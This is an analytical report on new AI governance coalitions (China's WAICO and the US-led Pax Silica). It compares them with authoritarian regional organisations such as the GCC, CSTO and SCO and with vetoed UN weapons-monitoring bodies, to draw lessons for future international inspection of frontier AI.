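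Members had already held a first meeting in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. In Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, an Iranian official is quoted saying some other members liked the idea. At the meeting, Iran also demanded affordable access to computing power and condemned the military use of AI by the United States and Israel. Members other than China are therefore trying to influence the agenda, though nothing suggests that Iran's proposals would displease Beijing.

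### The argument for joining

Many WAICO members had little part in earlier efforts to govern AI. Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the main AI summits between 2023 and 2026, and Beijing complained that they neglected developing countries, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World. Most WAICO members lack the chips, data and specialists to build advanced models, so they may care more about training and cheap access than about safety standards, as they may at the UN.

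UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported this argument in Shanghai, saying that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). By the same principle, WAICO would be a poor answer if China ended up running it.

China also offers open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which users can download and run on their own machines, often at much lower cost than American systems. Use of Chinese models exceeded use of American ones by 78% in the last week of June 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, according to figures cited by India's World. OpenRouter's customers can switch easily between models and are probably more sensitive to price than most, so the figure overstates how far Chinese models have spread. It does show that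 people choose Chinese models without pressure from a treaty.

The same article warns that countries may come to depend on Chinese models, cloud services and technical standards, and that this dependence could outlast a diplomatic agreement. The risk is greater for cloud services than for open-weight models. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it if relations with China break down, although it would still need chips and, eventually, a newer model. The downloaded model might also carry Chinese censorship. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis from before the signing, gives the example of a model that suppresses content about the right to protest wherever people use it.

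### Could the other members restrain China?

SESEC's account of the founding agreement does not mention a voting rule, financial contributions or a right to withdraw. These terms will largely determine China's formal power. If each of the 38 members has one vote, China would need 19 others for a simple majority and 25 others for two thirds. Under a consensus rule, China could block any decision, but so could every other member. China could make decisions alone only under a more unusual arrangement, such as votes in proportion to financial contributions, with China contributing a very large share.

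A state can have a lot of influence without such a rule. In Shanghai, China's president, Xi Jinping, promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. China could give more of these places to governments that support it. Spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, they would come to fewer than eight a year for each, which is hardly enough to win a vote. China could also offer its supporters cheap computing power or build data centres for them, and the Council would have no say in these bilateral deals.

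To restrain China, a WAICO member would need something China wants. For most members, the most obvious thing is their participation, since China can hardly claim to speak for developing countries if the larger ones leave. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa therefore have more leverage than their AI industries would suggest. Small states that rely on Chinese loans or equipment have less, and may prefer to stay quiet if they disagree with Beijing.

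Basu expects China to use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus and then coordinate positions at the UN. The members' 38 votes are a fifth of the General Assembly, too few to pass a resolution but enough to decide a close vote. The members did not vote as a bloc on Russia's AI draft at the UN in November 2026. China supported it but Zambia abstained, although Zambia is a founding member of WAICO and co-chairs China's UN group on AI capacity-building. This was only one vote, and WAICO had barely begun to work.

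Basu also wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. That is now out of date, because dozens of them have since signed up to WAICO. He still seems right that these countries prefer to deal with China, the EU and the United States at the same time. A government can join WAICO for the training and ignore China's views on how to control information.

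### What a host state gains

WAICO's agreement places its headquarters in Shanghai. A host does not get extra votes, but its officials can easily meet the staff, and its citizens are well placed to fill local jobs. The host also controls who may enter the country. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. The move caused the other members considerable trouble, and it was possible partly because the UN already had large premises there.

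The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life beyond national waters, entered into force in January 2026. Belgium has offered to host its secretariat in Brussels, Chile in Valparaíso and China in Xiamen. The secretariat will organise meetings, circulate information and help states carry out the treaty, but it won't decide which parts of the ocean to protect. The three governments evidently expect some benefit from hosting it, though their bids don't show whether they mainly want prestige, jobs or influence. China's bid is no more suspicious in this respect than Belgium's.

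How the parties will choose a host is more informative. Under the High Seas Treaty, they must choose the seat at their first conference, within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They can compare offers and ask for guarantees, such as a visa for every delegate. WAICO's members held no such contest because China proposed the organisation and its seat together. They could still demand guarantees in a headquarters agreement, the contract that sets out an organisation's rights in its host country. The choice of the Secretariat's first head will also matter, and WAICO was still settling its leadership in August.

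### Pax Silica's members and commitments

The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, an American technology think tank. The EU signed in June to make its chip supply more secure and create opportunities for European business, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

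On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the seven founders. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints it in full. The signatories call the protection of "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" a shared endeavour, and they resolve to set up working groups. The US announcement proposes five, on these subjects:

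- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation along the AI supply chain
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The Pax Silica declaration contains no voting rule, budget, secretariat or procedure for leaving. The US State Department convenes the meetings and publishes the lists of signatories. The group is therefore a coalition of states rather than a standing body, although working groups that met regularly under agreed rules would bring it closer to one.

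| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Founding agreement | Declarations |
| Signatories | 38 (November 2026) | 25 (August 2026) |
| Joint decisions | Council | No common organ |
| Administration | Secretariat in Shanghai | US State Department |
| Open to | Any state | "Friendly and trusted" countries |

Pax Silica addresses a real supply problem. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025. A country that relies on one supplier has good reason to look for others, whatever it thinks of American foreign policy. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of the initiative, called India's signature a stand against "weaponised dependency", according to Telegraph India's *India joins US-led Pax Silica club*. Countries that buy American chips could use the same phrase about the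 United States.

### Could the partners restrain the United States?

India's admission suggests that Washington largely decides who joins. The United States left India out at the launch, during a difficult period in their trade talks. Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration* reports that the omission caused concern in India. The United States admitted India in February 2026, after the two governments agreed on the framework of a trade deal. This sequence does not prove that the United States used membership as leverage in the talks, but the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, mentioned the trade deal and Pax Silica together as signs of better relations.

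An Indian official had said beforehand that India needed to "be at the high table" on critical minerals, as quoted in Mint's *What is Pax Silica, the US-led AI, supply chain bloc* (2026). This fits Gruber's account of states that join because others will go ahead without them. But India also wants its own chip industry, so it may well have joined even if exclusion would have done it no harm.

The United States cannot change its partners' export laws through Pax Silica; the San Francisco text refers only to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies". But the United States can restrict its own exports without consulting its partners. On 12 June 2026 it applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and foreign nationals temporarily lost access. India's World mentions no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic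 added safeguards, but the episode showed that membership does not guarantee access to American AI.

Some partners have strong leverage of their own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean companies supply other essential materials and components. A US-led embargo would fail if these suppliers ignored it. These companies also sell to Chinese customers, which gives their governments a reason to oppose very broad controls. These governments therefore have the means and the motive to restrain the group, more clearly than most members of WAICO do.

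The Netherlands has been cautious about its place in Pax Silica. Telegraph India counted it among the signatories in February, while Mint, citing the State Department, listed it as a participant that had not signed. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, argues that Europe's lack of a coherent semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining position. The EU's later signature gives European governments a way to act together, but they would still have to agree on what they want.

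The partners have obtained at least one small concession. The San Francisco Declaration uses President Trump's term "super intelligence" throughout, but a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence. The concession suggests that governments can object to American wording, though Washington lost nothing by accommodating them on this point.

### What outsiders could lose

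States outside Pax Silica could lose access to equipment and knowledge that they cannot easily get elsewhere. The San Francisco Declaration defines sensitive technologies partly by whether a hostile actor could use them to gain a military advantage or "undue economic leverage over the participants". The military criterion resembles ordinary export control, but the economic one could cover almost any industry in which a Chinese company became dominant, depending on what the participants consider undue.

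Pax Silica's declaration so far has no list of controlled items like those agreed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. The United States began its main restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in 2022, three years before Pax Silica was formed. The coalition would have to extend those restrictions, or get more suppliers to apply them, before anyone could attribute a loss of access to it.

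The coalition may also affect oversight in its member countries. By August, 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which ITIF describes as a text about wider access to AI and more investment in digital infrastructure. It is almost certainly the declaration covered in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), which says that nearly three dozen countries committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A national parliament could still pass a strict law, but American officials and companies could then accuse the government of breaking its word. Governments may have signed because they already opposed strict regulation, in which case the statement changed little.

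Outsiders have less to fear from WAICO at present. Any state can join, according to SESEC, and the organisation controls no scarce input. Harm would more likely come through technical standards, which India's World includes in WAICO's mandate, if these favoured Chinese suppliers, as some feared would happen at the ITU. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes Chinese openness as "openness to the diffusion of Chinese capabilities", which does not extend to free access to China's own market.

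### Conduct that would show entrenchment

No one has yet shown that either group has entrenched power. WAICO has only started to meet, and Pax Silica's working groups were still a proposal in November 2026. China's lead in cheap open-weight models and America's lead in chips both predate the groups, so neither lead is evidence of their effects.

Evidence of entrenchment in WAICO would include a privilege that the other members cannot remove, such as a permanent Chinese right to nominate the head of the Secretariat. It would also be informative if members abandoned UN voting positions they had held before WAICO discussed the subject. The case would be stronger if China withdrew training or equipment from a member that refused to follow. Members buying Chinese models because they were cheaper would not be evidence of entrenchment.

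If Pax Silica's participants shared a list of forbidden buyers, that would show coordination, but a list limited to military uses could be justified on security grounds. Refusing to supply a country because it had built a competing AI industry, or keeping a restriction after the security reason for it had gone, would look more like entrenchment. If the United States threatened a partner's chip supply because that partner planned to inspect American models, it would be using the coalition to block oversight.

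A member's departure from either group would test how much leverage the leading state has over the others. That leverage would be small if Brazil left WAICO and kept its existing contracts with Chinese companies, or if India left Pax Silica and could still buy American chips on the same terms as before.

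## Regional organisations that keep governments in power

WAICO and Pax Silica are too new for anyone to measure their effects, but some older bodies have decades of records. The best evidence that a standing body can entrench rulers comes from regional organisations whose members are mostly authoritarian, such as the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a group of six Arab monarchies, and the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a military alliance led by Russia. Protests against one ruler can encourage protests against his neighbours, so the members share an interest in stopping them.

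### How much longer governments last

In *Clubs of Autocrats*, the political scientist Maria Debre tested whether such organisations help their members' regimes survive. Her data cover 120 countries under authoritarian rule and 70 regional organisations between 1946 and 2010. She included organisations that deal with politics or security and left out purely technical ones. In her data, authoritarian regimes gave way to democracy 101 times and to another authoritarian regime, for example after a coup, 111 times.

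Her main measure, "autocratic density", captures how authoritarian a country's fellow members are in the organisations it belongs to. For each organisation, she averages the other members' scores in Polity, a dataset that rates how democratic governments are. She then uses the average from the most authoritarian organisation, because one should be enough to protect a government. The scale runs from 1 (fully democratic) to 21 (fully autocratic), with 0 for countries that belong to no organisation. Converted to this scale, the GCC's average over its lifetime is about 20, the CSTO's is 13 and the European Union's is just over 1.

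Debre used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates the risk that a regime ends in a given year if it has survived until then. In simplified form, the risk is h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx), where h₀(t) is the baseline risk after t years, x is the density score and β is its estimated effect. A negative β means that having more authoritarian fellow members is associated with a lower risk. The model also controls for economic growth, oil and mineral income, regime type, recent upheavals nearby and whether the country shares an organisation with a dominant authoritarian power.

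In the versions of the model in Debre's online appendix that use this measure, β for a transition to democracy lies between −0.055 and −0.088. Each extra point is therefore associated with a 5% to 8% lower yearly risk of democratisation, and ten extra points with a 43% to 59% lower risk. Debre also gives the result in years, with a regime in a highly authoritarian organisation lasting about 70 years before democratisation, compared with about 40 in a much less authoritarian one.

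The estimate in years is easier to believe than the claim in *Five Questions on How Dictators’ Clubs are Defending Autocracy* (Debre 2025) that membership of a club like the GCC makes survival more than six times as likely. That figure cannot refer to the yearly risk, because with the coefficients above, even a move from one end of the scale to the other would cut that risk by a factor of only three to six. The GCC is also an awkward example because all its members are monarchies, which seldom became democracies in Debre's data.

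Debre found no such protection against replacement by another authoritarian regime. In Zimbabwe, the Southern African Development Community blocked the publication of independent election reports after the disputed 2008 election and helped broker a deal that kept President Robert Mugabe in office. But it did not intervene when the army and his own party removed him in 2017. Debre argues that regional organisations respond differently because a democratic uprising may spread to other member states, while a coup inside the ruling party usually threatens only the leader.

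### Cause or selection

Rulers who are already secure may be more likely to join these organisations, so membership could coincide with survival without causing it. In Debre's data, authoritarian governments tend to join organisations with others like themselves, and she does not model the decision to join.

Debre's result on coups is some evidence that members were not simply more secure than other authoritarian governments, since more secure governments should also have suffered fewer coups. But the governments most determined to avoid democracy may still be the ones that choose to join organisations with each other. Neighbouring countries also resemble each other whether or not they share an organisation. When Debre controlled for the share of authoritarian states in the region, the effect of membership shrank a little but remained statistically significant.

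Cottiero and Haggard (2022), in *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule*, deal with selection more directly. They first estimated which authoritarian governments were likely to join more authoritarian organisations, then used that estimate to correct their main model. The main model covers 1951 to 2010 and predicts changes in a country's electoral democracy score on a 0-to-10 scale. When a government's fellow members were one standard deviation more authoritarian, its score was 0.07 points lower after one year and 0.31 points lower after five.

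These effects are small, and the correction is reliable only if the first estimate of who joins is accurate. Cottiero and Haggard ran the same test on democracies and found no relationship. This makes the causal account more plausible, because the relationship should be absent in democracies if these organisations mainly help rulers who already want to restrict opposition. Together, the two studies make some causal effect likely, but its size is uncertain.

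In Cottiero and Haggard's model, governments that shared more organisations with Russia became less democratic, while those that shared more with China became slightly more democratic. This is a reason not to treat every organisation with an authoritarian power in the same way. The data end in 2010, long before WAICO, so they are weak evidence of how China would behave in it.

### The means these bodies use

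Cottiero and Haggard also recorded what the organisations do. The table compares the 29 most authoritarian ones with their full sample of authoritarian organisations, which includes those 29.

| Activity or treaty commitment | Most authoritarian 29 | Full sample |
|---|---|---|
| "Stability" as a goal | 93% | 81% |
| Police cooperation | 83% | 54% |
| Action against terrorism | 79% | 58% |
| Election observers | 69% | 48% |
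| Loans or grants | 66% | 57% |
| Non-interference in politics | 62% | 46% |
| Joint military exercises | 52% | 30% |
| Military intervention in a member state | 41% | 22% |
| Mutual defence | 38% | 22% |
| Condemnation of coups | 14% | 13% |

Democracies also cooperate on policing and lend each other money, so engaging in one of these practices is not evidence of abuse. The overall pattern is more informative, because the most authoritarian organisations engage in almost all of these practices more often than other organisations do. Few of them condemn coups, which fits Debre's finding that such organisations do not prevent coups.

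Regional organisations can help a government stay in power with little effort by sending election observers. After the disputed 2011 election in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the United States and the EU questioned President Joseph Kabila's victory. Five African organisations then issued a joint statement saying they were satisfied with the vote, and the American and European criticism softened. The statement gave Kabila approval from outside the country, which he could not have produced himself.

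### Bahrain, 2011

Protests for political reform began in Bahrain in February 2011. The GCC responded first with money, and on 10 March it promised Bahrain and Oman at least $10 billion each over ten years for housing and infrastructure. Four days later, Saudi-led troops entered Bahrain as part of the Peninsula Shield Force, a joint force that the GCC had created in 1982. The GCC may have prepared this deployment before it promised the money.

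King Hamad had asked for the troops and described their arrival as joint defence cooperation. Under the GCC's mutual defence commitment, members treat aggression against one as aggression against all. The commitment is meant for foreign attacks, but most of the protesters were Bahrainis, so the GCC presented the intervention as a response to Iranian meddling.

The king later appointed an international commission to investigate. It found no evidence linking Iran to the uprising, according to VOA News' *Bahrain Rights Report Finds Government Used Excessive Force* (2011). The finding is more credible because the king who appointed the commission had reason to want the opposite result.

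At least 35 people died in the unrest, including members of the security forces. The commission found that Bahrain's own forces had used excessive force and tortured detainees, and PBS reported that Shiites had lost their jobs in a purge. The state of emergency lasted until June. Bahrain's democracy score fell markedly. The monarchy received a second aid package before the 2018 elections.

The GCC's effect is harder to judge. The report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry (2011) records that the crown prince had been negotiating with political parties, so some reform was at least conceivable. But Bahrain's forces might have crushed the protests unaided, and Saudi Arabia could have sent troops under a bilateral agreement instead.

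Debre argues that Saudi Arabia needed the legitimacy of a joint force. Its later dispute with Qatar, another GCC member, supports her argument. Kuwait and Oman stayed neutral, so Saudi Arabia could not use the GCC against Qatar and had to impose sanctions outside it. Saudi Arabia, the GCC's strongest member, could therefore use it for intervention only when the others agreed.

### Kazakhstan, January 2022

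In the first days of 2022, protests over fuel prices spread across Kazakhstan and often became violent. On 5 January President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called the participants terrorists acting for foreign powers, according to JURIST's *Russia, allies to deploy ‘peacekeeping troops’ to Kazakhstan amid protest crackdown* (2022). That day he asked the CSTO for help. PISM's *The CSTO Operation in Kazakhstan* explains that his request went to Armenia, which then held the chair.

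By the next day Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had announced a temporary deployment, and troops were on their way. *CSTO to send collective peacekeeping forces to Kazakhstan* (Prime Minister of Armenia, 2022) cites Article 4 of the CSTO's founding treaty as the legal basis and mentions external interference. Article 4 is a mutual defence clause, so Tokayev, like King Hamad, had to describe a domestic crisis as a foreign attack. In both cases the government that wanted the troops also supplied the evidence that it was entitled to them.

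Accounts conflict on how the decision was made. Meduza's *Technically legal* (2022) says that the CSTO's council of leaders approved the mission unanimously. *CSTO Deployed in Kazakhstan Crisis*, published by MECACS, an institute at the University of St Andrews, says that Tokayev appealed directly to Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and that the procedure bypassed the council. A CSTO statement (2022) helps to reconcile the two accounts. It reports that the CSTO's secretary general told the leaders on 10 January that his staff had drafted a formal decision in line with what they had already agreed. The leaders probably consented informally within hours and left the paperwork for later. Each could have refused, but none had time to check whether a foreign attack had taken place.

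National law provided one further check, since Kyrgyzstan's parliament had to approve the country's contingent. It voted to send 150 peacekeepers after the mission had been announced. A refusal would have kept them at home but would not have stopped the Russian deployment.

The mission was short. Tokayev asked for it to end from 13 January, and the CSTO reported on 19 January that all its troops had left without casualties. More than 200 people had died in the unrest, and Tokayev stayed in office. Russia, which had supplied most of the force, gained less lasting control than many observers expected. In June 2022, sitting beside Putin at a conference in St Petersburg, Tokayev declined to recognise the Russian-backed separatist republics in Ukraine.

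Kazakhstan is the only member to which the CSTO has ever sent forces, according to *Sovereignty and alliance purpose in regional international society*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu. In September 2022 Armenia asked for help after Azerbaijan attacked it, and the CSTO sent a fact-finding mission. Armenia, which had announced the Kazakh operation eight months earlier, had a far better claim than Kazakhstan to be the victim of a foreign attack. The text of the mutual defence clause evidently mattered less than whether the other members, above all Russia, wanted to act.

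### The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's lists

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) helps its members without sending troops. China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded it in 2001, and India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus joined later. Its members have agreed to act together against terrorism, separatism and extremism, share information on suspects and make them subject to extradition. The Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure, a permanent office in Tashkent, supports this work and reportedly keeps blacklists and a database of suspects, their networks and their funding.

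In 2010 a representative of the World Uyghur Congress, a human rights organisation that China classes as terrorist, tried to visit Kyrgyzstan and learned that he was on a list of banned persons. He travelled on to Kazakhstan, where officials detained him and told him he could not enter any country in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO). Cottiero and Haggard use his case to show how one government's terrorist label can keep a person out of other countries. China did not have to persuade the public in either country that he was dangerous, and he had no obvious way to contest the listing.

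Governments have good reasons to share the names of people who plan bombings, and after the attacks of September 2001 the UN Security Council told them to cooperate against terrorism. The SCO's convention also defines its three offences in terms of violence. The danger is that each government decides who fits the definition, with little outside scrutiny. Extradition can also send refugees back to the state they fled, which international law forbids if they face persecution there.

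The lists have not made the members' governments immovable. Kyrgyzstan went through periods of liberalisation as a member, and Uzbekistan later made modest reforms.

At their summit in Tianjin in September 2025, SCO leaders agreed to set up a new centre in Tashkent for countering security threats and endorsed cooperation on AI. An AI system that searched for wanted people across borders would go well beyond these paper commitments. Members would need to share photographs or travel records in a common format and let each other's software search them. Evidence of such sharing would be more worrying than another summit declaration, because a face recognition system can check every traveller against a list at very little extra cost.

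### What carries over to frontier AI

The interventions show that a consensus rule protects only those who have a seat. Any CSTO leader could have vetoed the mission to Kazakhstan, but none wanted to do so for the protesters, who had no vote. An AI body that decided by consensus among governments or companies would have the same weakness if all its members benefited from keeping inspectors out. Adding members would help only if some of the new ones had a reason to object.

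A future AI project might have an emergency clause that lets its members suspend inspections if one of them is under attack. If that member could declare the attack itself and get approval within a day, the other members would be in much the same position as the CSTO's leaders in January 2022.

The analogy is much weaker for control of AI itself. The GCC, CSTO and SCO protected rulers at home, but none of them locked in a global distribution of power or kept outsiders from catching up. Member governments could all stay in power, so they risked little by helping a neighbour. States competing to build the best AI system cannot all lead, and any of them might gain by leaving the others behind.

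Debre's result on coups suggests that a coalition of AI powers would be weakest against threats from within. Authoritarian governments helped each other against shared threats but did little when a rival inside the regime seized power, which is also how an AI-enabled coup might begin. AI powers might likewise resist outside inspectors together for years and still fail to stop one member from using AI against the others.

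## Weapons monitoring ended by a Security Council veto

Russia has twice used its UN Security Council veto to block the renewal of a working investigation, one into chemical attacks in Syria and the other into sanctions on North Korea. Other governments replaced both, with uneven success. Many proposals for AI inspection borrow from weapons control, so the inspections could depend on renewal in the same way.

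### The panel on North Korea

The Security Council began imposing sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme in 2006. In 2009 it created a panel of experts to analyse evidence of violations for its sanctions committee. The panel had eight members when it closed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The Secretary-General appointed the experts, who included Russian and Chinese nationals. They reported twice a year.

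The panel would close unless the Council renewed its mandate every year, but the sanctions have no expiry date. Russia could therefore end the monitoring alone by vetoing the renewal. Lifting the sanctions would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

Council members postponed a vote planned for 22 March 2024 to allow more negotiations. On 28 March, 13 of the 15 members voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed the text, as recorded by Security Council Report (2024), an organisation that follows the Council's work. The mandate ran out on 30 April.

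Russia claimed that the panel had stopped carrying out its obligations. Russia had also wanted the Council to review the sanctions themselves regularly, which was not unreasonable for measures that had lasted 18 years. But Russia had a direct interest in closing the panel. The experts had been investigating reports that North Korea was supplying arms for Russia's war in Ukraine, in breach of the sanctions.

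### The eleven-country replacement

In October 2024 eleven countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Its steering committee first met in Washington in February 2025, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). The team's first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, came out in May 2025, more than a year after the UN panel's last one.

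Its second report, in October 2025, covered hacking and the North Korean IT workers who earn money abroad for their government. The team found that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion between January and September, including $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. In January 2026 the US State Department alleged that the hackers had stolen another $400 million since the report, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

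The quality of the work does not seem to have suffered. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) rates the October report among the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber activity. The October report drew on information from member governments, private companies and public sources. This method works better for hacking than for smuggling through Russian or Chinese territory, because hacking victims and the companies that trace stolen cryptocurrency are mostly willing to talk. Neither the MSMT nor the UN panel could inspect sites in North Korea, but the panel could question any government in the Security Council's name.

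The greater loss is in legitimacy. All eleven governments already favoured strict enforcement, and they decide what the team investigates, so it is unlikely to report a violation by one of them. The UN panel's findings were easier to trust when experts from rival powers had worked on them together. North Korea has called the new team "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, according to ThePrint's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026). That is weak evidence of lost legitimacy, since North Korea also rejects the sanctions that the UN panel monitored. A better test would be whether governments outside the eleven act on the team's findings.

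### The end of the Syria investigation

A Security Council veto had already ended an investigation in 2017. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty banning these weapons. Its fact-finding mission in Syria could determine whether they had been used, but had no mandate to identify who used them. In 2015 the Council, with Russia's support, created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the perpetrators.

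The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the use of the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They also blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks, as the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) records, which makes it harder to argue that the investigators had set out to blame one side.

The Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate came up for renewal every year. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, Uruguay's representative recalled that a delay in 2016 had stopped the work for six months and that many experienced staff had left. On 24 October 2017, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun was due, the Council voted on extending the mandate for another year. Russia wanted to read the report first and vetoed the extension.

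Supporters answered that linking renewal to the report would politicise the investigation. They had the better argument, because investigators have a reason to go easy on a government that will read their findings before deciding whether they keep their jobs. Russia's complaint about timing also looks weaker because on 17 November, three weeks after the report came out, Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the mechanism for 30 days while members discussed improvements. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said he could accept any extension once members had corrected the mechanism's "fundamental flaws", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). The mandate expired at midnight that day.

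Russia had offered a draft resolution that would extend the mandate for one year on Russian terms. Bolivia put the draft to a vote on 16 November, and it received four votes, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. If the mandate had continued by default, Russia would have needed nine votes to change how the investigators worked. Because the mandate was about to expire, Russia could instead leave the majority to choose between its terms and no investigation.

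### The OPCW vote of June 2018

Supporters of the investigation then moved the task to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. Each of its 193 members has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties. If members cannot reach consensus on a question of substance within 24 hours, they can decide it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, not counting abstentions.

Eleven countries requested a special session, at which Britain proposed that the OPCW's secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) shows how the opponents worked together. They proposed five amendments, none of which got more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew a joint draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the British text passed. These moves are much better evidence of coordination than similar votes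 alone.

The table sets this decision beside the other main votes on the two investigations.

| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Extend Syria investigation by a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Same, US draft | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Same, on Russia's terms | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
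| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend Syria investigation by 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Vetoed |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW | Let secretariat name perpetrators in Syria | 82 | 24 | 26 | Adopted |
| 28 March 2024 | Security Council | Extend North Korea panel by a year | 13 | 1 | 1 | Vetoed |

The British proposal needed 71 of the 106 votes that counted and got 82. SIPRI reports that another 26 states abstained. If abstentions had counted toward the two-thirds threshold, the proposal would have needed 88 votes and failed. Not all the opponents were close allies of Russia or Syria. India, South Africa and the Philippines voted against, and India thought the decision gave the OPCW's Director-General too much unchecked power, according to Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons*.

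### Was the decision lawful?

Russia argued that neither the Conference nor the secretariat had any power to attribute responsibility for an attack. Its Foreign Ministry wrote in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) that members could add that power only by amending the treaty, and that attribution was in any case part of the Security Council's exclusive right to coerce states. An amendment fails if a single party votes against it, so the route Russia recommended would have given it a veto that it otherwise lacked at the OPCW.

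The argument could still be right, and one scholar who examined it agreed with its conclusion. In *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, Orakhelashvili (2020) rejected the claim that only the Security Council may identify perpetrators, because a finding of responsibility is not in itself coercion. He objected instead to the division of work inside the OPCW. The treaty gives the secretariat the technical job of checking what weapons states possess, and he thought judging their conduct in a war was a different kind of task. He also complained that the Conference had given the secretariat a "blank cheque" without saying how it would control the results.

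The decision's supporters relied on the treaty's broad wording, which lets the Conference review compliance and decide any matter related to the treaty. Orakhelashvili himself quotes a clause that lets the Conference delegate functions to the secretariat. That clause seems to favour the supporters, though it may not let the Conference delegate a task the treaty never mentions. His worry about control is harder to dismiss, because a majority that can create an investigation without the accused state's consent can also create a biased one.

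Russia and its allies next tried to limit the new powers and their funding. In the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of elected members, the budget at first fell just short of a two-thirds majority, according to CBW Events, which documents chemical and biological weapons diplomacy. Members then voted 29 to 3 to send it to the full Conference. On 20 November 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 30 to reject a Russian-backed attempt to curb the secretariat's powers, The Moscow Times (2018) reported. The Conference then adopted a budget that paid for the investigation.

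The June decision has no end date, so those who wanted to undo it needed two thirds of the votes. Russia has not accepted the outcome, and its envoy still calls attribution a breach of the OPCW's mandate in TASS's *OPCW's new 'blame office' undermines organization’s credibility*.

### Findings without access

The OPCW's new investigation team began work in June 2019, 19 months after the joint mechanism had lapsed. Chemical attacks at Saraqib and Douma took place between those dates, and the lapse delayed any official finding about who was responsible. It did not necessarily encourage the attacks, since Syrian forces had also used chemical weapons while the joint mechanism was operating.

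The team has issued five reports and attributed six attacks to the forces of Syria's former president, Bashar al-Assad, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. The deadliest was at Douma in April 2018, where chlorine killed 43 people whom investigators identified by name. The investigators found "reasonable grounds" to blame a Syrian military helicopter, a lower standard than a criminal court would require, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. In April 2021, the findings in the team's first two reports led OPCW members to suspend Syria's right to vote in the organization. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*.

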